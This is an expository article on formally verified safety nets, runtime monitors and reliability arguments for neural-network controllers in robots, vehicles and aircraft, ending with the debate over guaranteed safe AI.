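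In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues worked with a much larger machine, a self-driving version of the Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle owned by a US Army research centre. They proved that a vehicle can always reach suitable waypoints if it takes only actions from a defined safe set, and used ModelPlex to turn the proof into a check on a neural controller. The proof took several person-months. It simplifies the vehicle to a single point on flat ground with steering that responds instantly.

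In a simple simulation with similar assumptions, the network reached more than 99 percent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked. The physical vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more realistic simulator. The Army's testers then found that the network followed paths more closely than the existing controller but sometimes accelerated too hard. The safety net still contained the old model, however, and the team describes it as "not yet applicable to the real vehicle".

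If the real steering always lags behind the model, a strict monitor will correctly detect a violation in almost every turn, and the fallback will do most of the driving. The shield for the simulated highway car had a similar problem, since a strict version would have been off in most states. A monitor is useful only if the model is accurate enough for violations to be rare, and engineers have to establish this before deployment by measuring the gap between the model and the real system.

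### Repeating the proof while the robot drives

A robot can also compute a new reachability proof every fraction of a second. Each proof then covers only the next few moments from the robot's current state, which is much easier than covering a whole range of starting states. It can include obstacles that nobody knew about in advance.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, using a laptop simulation of a Turtlebot 3, the same type of small robot that Amir and colleagues used. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to make a left turn in an empty area, then placed obstacles in its way. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express computed where the network could take the robot over the next 10 steps. If this reachable set touched a detected obstacle, a conventional controller took over and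 steered around it. The tool continued to analyse the network, which regained control once its reachable set was clear.

Each calculation has to finish before the next one is due. With 10 steps it took less than 0.2 seconds, as long as the polynomials approximating the motion were of degree 3 or lower. With 15 steps it took about 0.26 seconds, which is too slow. Looking further ahead also made the robot spend more time under its backup controller, because the reachable set widens with every step and overlaps obstacles that the robot would not have hit. Going from 10 steps to 30 increased that time from 21 to 29 seconds, and the whole trip from about 78 seconds to 89.

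A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for a Turtlebot, which moves at most 4.4 centimetres in that time, but a car on a highway at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

In the published example runs, the robot got around single and multiple obstacles. The study shows that the computation is fast enough for a small network and a slow robot, but Yang and colleagues give no collision counts, so it is unclear how much safer the computation makes the robot. The safety argument assumes that the backup controller always avoids the obstacle and returns the robot to a state that the network can handle, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. The analysis also starts from the robot's estimated position and makes no allowance for error in that estimate, so a 10-centimetre error would shift the entire reachable set by 10 centimetres.

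### A shield for a robot with a large model

Many newer robots use foundation models, which are networks pretrained on images and text and are far too large for any verification tool. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the controller in two. A large network condenses the camera image and the spoken or written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 neurons, uses this list and the readings of dedicated safety sensors to choose the action.

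For indoor navigation, the safety sensors are 11 laser rays with a range of 3 metres, spread over the front half-circle. The possible actions are forward, left and right. Five rules forbid certain actions near obstacles. One forbids driving forward if the three central rays all measure 20 centimetres or less. The analysis must show that the module obeys the rules for every list of numbers the large network could send, so a misread image or instruction cannot invalidate the result.

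These properties concern only the network, and the certificate is statistical. Before deployment, ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into regions and uses sampled points to certify some of them as safe. For the physical robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, it certified 77.1 percent of the input domain. The stated guarantee, with 97.6 percent confidence, is that at most 0.5 percent of this certified part breaks a rule. When an input falls outside the certified part, a shield checks the module's action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

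The 77.1 percent is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The rules apply only when two or three neighbouring rays all read 20 centimetres or less. If all combinations of readings between 0 and 3 metres count equally, the rules apply to fewer than 1 percent of them, so even a module that always drove forward would satisfy the rules in more than 99 percent. A robot in a small room, however, meets close obstacles far more often.

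Corsi and colleagues ran the robot for 18 episodes in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres.

| | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Collided | 0% | 27.8% |

The shield intervened in 7.8 percent of the steps. If the 27.8 percent collision rate without the shield also came from 18 episodes, there were 5 collisions. If the shield had no effect, all 5 would fall in the unshielded episodes only about 2 percent of the time, so the shield very probably helped. The true collision rate with the shield could still be substantial. Its exact 95 percent upper bound, calculated as for failure-free simulator trials, is $1 - 0.05^{1/18}$, or about 15 percent.

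This record is evidence about the shielded robot, not the network. Without the shield, the network with the 77.1 percent certificate collided in 27.8 percent of its episodes, which is the relevant figure if the shield fails. In the simulated versions of indoor navigation, which had an overhead view of the room, unshielded controllers broke the safety rules in only 1.3 and 2.7 percent of episodes. An engineer who saw only the shielded results could not tell that the network had become so much more dangerous on the real robot.

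The equal success rates also mean the shield did not turn collisions into arrivals. Seven of the 18 shielded episodes ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. In one simulated version, the shield replaced only 1.1 percent of the actions, but the success rate fell from 80.1 to 68.2 percent.

### Faulty sensors

Corsi and colleagues state that the shield preserves safety as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. The shield tolerates errors in other equipment. In one episode, the position tracker gave the wrong location, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles because the shield uses only the laser.

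When none of the laser beams around a given direction returns a valid reading, the robot's software sets that ray to 3 metres, the laser's maximum range. The same fault sent the verified racing cars into walls. The software averages neighbouring beams, which protects against isolated dropouts but not against a wide metal panel. The safety module and the shield would receive the same false reading from such a panel, and the shield would approve the action that causes the collision.

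Averaging also delays the readings. The software averages the last three to five scans, taken about ten times a second, so with five scans the reading is 0.2 seconds old on average. At the simulated robot's top speed of 25 centimetres per second, an obstacle straight ahead that appears to be 20 centimetres away is really at 15. The rays are also spaced so widely that a pole 5 centimetres wide, 20 centimetres straight ahead, blocks only the central one, and none of the five rules applies to a single ray.

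Comparing readings over time can reveal some sensor faults. If a ray's reading jumps from 0.75 metres to 5 within a tenth of a second along a straight wall, the racing car's motion cannot explain the change, since the car travels at most 24 centimetres in that time. But near a corner, a correct reading can jump that far when the ray passes the edge of the wall. The comparison misses a surface that deflects the beam from the start of a run, because the reading never jumps. A second type of sensor, such as a bumper or an ultrasonic rangefinder, would help more because a shiny surface does not affect it in the same way.

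### Late warnings

A correct warning is useful only if there is time to act on it and something safe to do. If the racing car can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 96 centimetres to stop from its top speed of 2.4 metres per second, so a warning 50 centimetres from a wall comes too late. An earlier warning needs a longer prediction, which produces more false alarms, as the Turtlebot's 30-step analysis did.

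The fallback's proof also relies on assumptions, often from the same model. A monitor may correctly detect that a road is more slippery than the controller's proof assumed, but if the fallback is an emergency stop that engineers proved safe on a dry road, that proof no longer applies either. A stuck fin on the underwater vehicle is also a clear violation, and a monitor can detect it from the vehicle's motion. But if the planned response is a sharp turn away from the pipeline, the vehicle needs that fin to turn.

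## How much should a proof raise confidence that a system is safe?

Before a machine goes into service, someone has to judge how likely it is to be safe. A proof can supply only part of the confidence they need, and a short calculation separates that part from the part that must come from other sources.

### The value of a proof

Let $a$ be the probability that all the verification assumptions hold throughout a run, including the assumption that the verification tool has no bug that affects the result. When they hold, a sound proof guarantees a safe run. When they don't, the run may be safe anyway, and $q$ is the probability of that. Then

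$$P(\text{safe}) = a + (1-a)\,q.$$

Since $q$ cannot be negative, the probability of a safe run is at least $a$. But evidence about $a$ has to come from measurements of the real sensors, plant and surroundings, because the proof contains none.

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 0.4. If the assumptions hold in 95 percent of runs, 97 percent of runs are safe. If they hold in 40 percent, only 64 percent are safe, even though the proof is the same.

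The verified racing cars were also safe in 64 percent of their runs in the unmodified hallway, but this doesn't show that $a$ was 0.4 there. The values $a = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$ also give 64 percent, as do $a = 0.64$ and $q = 0$. The observed safe rate does set an upper limit on $a$. A verified controller can crash only if an assumption fails, so the assumptions must have failed in at least 36 of those 100 runs. To separate $a$ from $q$, a team would have to record whether the assumptions held in each run, which is what runtime monitors are for.

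If the controller has probability $p$ of a safe run when the assumptions hold, a proof raises $p$ to 1, and by the formula this adds $a(1-p)$ to our confidence. If simulation has already shown that the controller fails in fewer than 1 percent of runs in the model, the proof adds less than one percentage point. In the example with $a = 0.95$, making the assumptions hold in 99 percent of runs would add 2.4 points. The developers of a small warehouse robot, which can survive an occasional bump, would probably do better to spend their time on its sensors than on a proof.

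A proof is worth more where even rare failures are unacceptable, as with the collision-avoidance networks that failed about once in 88,000 simulated encounters. But its assumptions must then be as dependable as the system needs to be. With $q = 0.4$, keeping failures below one in a billion requires the assumptions to fail less than 1.7 times in a billion.

### Testing alone

Physical testing measures the probability of a safe run directly, without knowing $a$ or $q$, but it takes many runs. By the formula used for simulated trials, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails takes 2,995 independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number rises to about 4,740. A delivery robot that makes one-hour trips would have to drive around the clock for four months to complete 2,995 of them.

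The runs also have to be representative. Test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and the check that decides whether each one passed must be sound (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). Ten runs past the same metal door frame do not count as ten independent runs if the robot will work in many buildings.

Test results apply only to the controller that was tested. If engineers retrain the network, they have to start counting test runs from zero again. With a proof, they can run the verification tool on the new network and keep most of their measurements of the scanner and motors, because that hardware hasn't changed. They need new measurements if the new network takes the machine into states where nobody measured the errors, such as tighter turns at higher speed.

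### A complex controller with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine test results for one component with a proof about another. They started with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

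If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, they will usually fail together on more than one in a million, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail on a hundredth of the hard demands, or one demand in 10,000. This is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest.

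Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying two different kinds of probability. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. They assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the complex channel does. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. Therefore

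$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Showing that failure rate with 95 percent confidence by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

The first number, the failure rate, comes from tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing credible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. A proof is evidence for the second number, the chance that a component is imperfect, but even a valid proof doesn't make the component perfect, because the specification may be wrong. For thoroughly analysed software, they consider chances of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such figures.

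For a robot, the neural controller would be the complex channel and a shield would be the simple one. This arrangement suits formal methods because a shield can be small enough to verify completely even when the network is too large. However, the 1 percent is a degree of belief about one design, so if a manufacturer puts the same shield in 10,000 cars and it turns out to be imperfect, all 10,000 have the fault.

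A backup can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. A car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. Littlewood and Rushby count these failures separately from failures to act, multiply the rate of each kind by the harm it causes, and add the results. Suppose that a car meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and that its controller and backup both fail in one of 50,000 such situations, causing one crash in 50 million hours. If the backup also brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of these stops causes a crash, needless braking causes one crash in a million hours, which is 50 times as many.

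### Weighting a partial proof by use

Often a tool can verify a controller from some starting states but not from others. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, turn such a partial result into an estimated failure rate. Their test case is the BlueROV2, a small underwater robot that has to dock in a cage inside a water tank. They divide the starting states into regions, run a reachability analysis for each one, and weight the results by an operational profile, which gives the probability that a mission starts in each region. With $w_i$ as the weight of region $i$, and $s_i$ equal to 1 if the region passed and 0 if it didn't, the estimate is

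$$F = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - s_i).$$

Suppose 70 percent of missions start directly in front of the cage, 20 percent start off to one side, and 10 percent start right beside the cage's frame. If the tool verifies the first two regions but not the third, the estimated failure rate is 10 percent, even if the third region takes up half the tank. The certificate for the shielded Stretch robot did not weight cases by how likely they were.

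Dong and colleagues estimated the operational profile using real data from the tank and applied the method to 500 starting states. Their reachability tool, a modified version of POLAR, averaged 6.7 seconds on a test that took the original 128.5 seconds. The original also accumulated error so quickly that almost every starting region looked unsafe. Later, He and colleagues used the faster version to calculate their safety score for navigation controllers. The score weights every recorded state equally, so its operational profile is the distribution of states in the recorded runs.

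The method gave a higher failure rate than ordinary random simulation of the same robot, as expected, because it counts a region as failed whenever the tool finds no proof that it is safe. Part of the difference comes from the analysis overestimating failures, and part may come from rare failures that random simulation missed, but we cannot tell how much is due to each from the two totals alone. The controller appeared fairly unreliable under both methods, which Dong and colleagues attribute to training that rewarded quick docking and ignored safety.

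The researchers ran the physical robot only from starting points that the analysis had found safe, to avoid crashing it into the cage. The paper illustrates one successful docking and gives no count of runs. It therefore offers slight evidence that the analysis matches the robot's real behaviour, but no evidence that it correctly distinguishes safe starting points from unsafe ones.

The estimated profile stabilised as Dong and colleagues added samples, which they take as a sign that the sampling was reliable. But this shows only that they had enough data about starts in that tank. A robot that docks in a harbour with a current would need a new profile. It would also need a new model, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires complete information about the robot's physics and surroundings.

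One calculation can account for both a partial proof and doubtful assumptions. Let $a$ be the probability that the assumptions hold and $V$ the probability that a mission starts in a verified region. If these events are independent, the probability of a safe run is at least $aV$, which is 85.5 percent when $a = 0.95$ and $V = 0.9$. If they may be related, the lower bound drops to $a + V - 1$, or 85 percent.

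*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines an operational profile with verification results in a similar way for classifiers, networks that sort their inputs into categories. The resulting estimate is part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. An assurance case can also present the evidence for the model alongside the proof that relies on it.

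### When the proof and the tests share a mistake

Combining evidence works only if a mistake in one piece would probably show up in another. A proof and a simulation built on the same equations don't meet this condition. If the equations for the laser scanner left out the reflective door frames in the racing-car hallway, both the proof and the simulation would leave them out too.

Suppose that engineers are 80 percent sure that their model of the scanner fits a new building. Their verified controller would be safe in every run if the model fits, but in only 40 percent of runs if it doesn't, so their confidence in a safe run is 88 percent. They then simulate 3,000 runs with the same scanner model, and all of them are safe. This should not change their confidence, because the simulated runs would have been safe whether or not the model fits the building. Five safe runs in the building are much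 better evidence. If the model were wrong, all five would be safe only about 1 percent of the time, so the engineers' confidence in the model should rise from 80 percent to 99.7 percent.

Those five runs are only weak evidence against smaller errors, though. If a wrong model would cause a crash in only one run in 100, five safe runs would raise confidence in the model from 80 percent to just 81. A handful of physical runs can rule out a gross error, but ruling out one that rarely causes a crash takes close to as many runs as testing alone would.

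Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared mistakes with an extra term, $C$, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that the system is certain to fail if there is such a fault, which gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$. With $p_A$ at one in 1,000 and $p_B$ at one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000, half of it from shared faults. If both probabilities fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Better proofs and longer tests of the separate channels cannot reduce the total below $C$. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

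The value of $C$ should be much higher for a robot whose controller and shield both use one laser scanner. Without the shield, the Stretch robot's network collided in 27.8 percent of its episodes. If its shield had a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the product of the two probabilities would be about 0.3 percent. But if an engineer estimates a 2 percent chance that the scanner has a fault that misleads both parts, the limit rises to about 2.3 percent, nearly all of it from the scanner.

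Aircraft have had failures of this kind. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, involving an Airbus A330 with a poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of its angle to the airflow. They comment that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has diverse channels.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 incident on an Airbus A340. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the system put the one it rated healthier in charge. That computer issued the correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. Another component monitored the fuel level independently, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The underlying mistake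 was in the designers' method for assessing a computer's health. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties that come from the safety argument for the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank, because the mistake is often in the requirements for a single component.

Even without shared faults, an assessor's beliefs about the two channels can depend on each other. If the complex channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should also become less sure of the backup. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this dependence in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. An assessor can avoid modelling it by multiplying the two claimed limits on failure and adding the doubts about them, a method Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo. An assessor who is 95 percent confident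 that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent confident of the same for $p_B$, can be at least 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds however the two doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed 5 plus 10 percent. But the remaining 15 percent doubt leaves open any higher failure rate.

Tests are less likely to share a proof's mistakes if they don't rely on the proof's equations. Physical runs are the best choice, but a separate simulator also helps. In the highway study, disagreements between the proof's model and the simulator revealed that simulated drivers almost never braked hard. A simulator written from the proof's equations would have agreed with the model, so the team would not have noticed this.

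### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has the strictest numerical targets, and Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual one. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic types of failure, there are 100 types in all. To expect no more than one catastrophe over the life of the fleet, each type of failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

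Nobody can test software to that level before it flies, so certification relies heavily on how engineers developed it. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this process as gathering evidence that the software may be perfect. Neural networks don't fit the process well. It depends on tracing source code to functional requirements, and nobody can directly trace the details of a trained network that way, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on draft guidelines for machine learning in aviation.

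The first issue of these guidelines covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. It also excludes functions more critical than level C on aviation's scale, which runs from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). Most of the controllers in the physical experiments learned by reinforcement or by evolution strategies, so comparable controllers for aircraft would fall outside the first issue, however good their proofs were.

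In aircraft certification, a proof can support one objective among many, alongside requirements for data and performance, but it does not certify the whole aircraft system. A March 2025 video in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* series covers the use of formal methods in the draft guidelines. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the aircraft-equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. These assessments would serve some key objectives in EASA's guidance for AI that assists people or works with them. The report deliberately recommends no particular method or tool.

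EASA's rules for trustworthy AI are unfinished. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to those comments in September 2026. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

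SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish their guidelines in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists them as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

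### Can a model of the world be good enough?

People who hope to use proofs for far more capable AI systems disagree about a similar question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within that model. Closed-loop proofs for cars and drones have the same three parts, so they are an early, small-scale test of the idea.

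Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the physical world. In the formula for a safe run, their objection is that nobody could show that $a$ is high, so even a flawless proof could guarantee very little.

Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that machines such as self-driving cars often work in an open context, meaning surroundings that nobody can specify completely enough to define the right behaviour for every situation. Conditions also change over time, and sensors can give false readings, as when a manhole cover produces a false radar reflection. For an automatic emergency brake, engineers in principle only need to identify a set of safe states and prove that braking never takes the car out of it. The proof may be manageable, but identifying the set requires knowing what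 can happen on a road. Rueß and Burton want engineers to measure uncertainty at every stage and reduce it to an acceptable level, though they describe parts of their own argument as speculative.

A defender of guaranteed safety can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it includes whatever really happens. The highway proof allows for the car in front to brake at any moment, so it doesn't have to predict when that will happen. This approach works when a few physical limits, such as the hardest braking that tyres allow, cover all the possibilities. It works less well for a reflected laser ray, because the range of possible readings is so wide.

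Another reply is to restrict the surroundings instead of modelling all of them. A company that owns a warehouse can cover the shiny surfaces, keep people out of certain aisles and measure the floor. This raises $a$ directly, but the guarantee applies only inside the warehouse. Runtime monitors can extend the guarantee somewhat.

None of these replies fully answers the objection about factors nobody thought of. An engineer can allow for a wide range of floor friction, but not for a variable missing from the model.

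Current tools are also far from being able to verify the systems that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. No controller in the 2026 verification benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons. Splitting the controller, as on the Stretch robot, is probably more promising than verifying all of it, because only the small safety module needs a certificate. But this works only for harms that a simple sensor can detect. Five rules about laser distances can describe a collision with a wall, but nobody has comparable rules for whether a system's advice will mislead a reader.

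Measurements could settle much of the dispute for physical machines. If a proof's assumptions failed in only one run in a million over years of ordinary use, the critics' objection would be much weaker for that machine. None of the physical experiments described so far, with cars, ground robots or drones, measured how often all of a proof's assumptions held.
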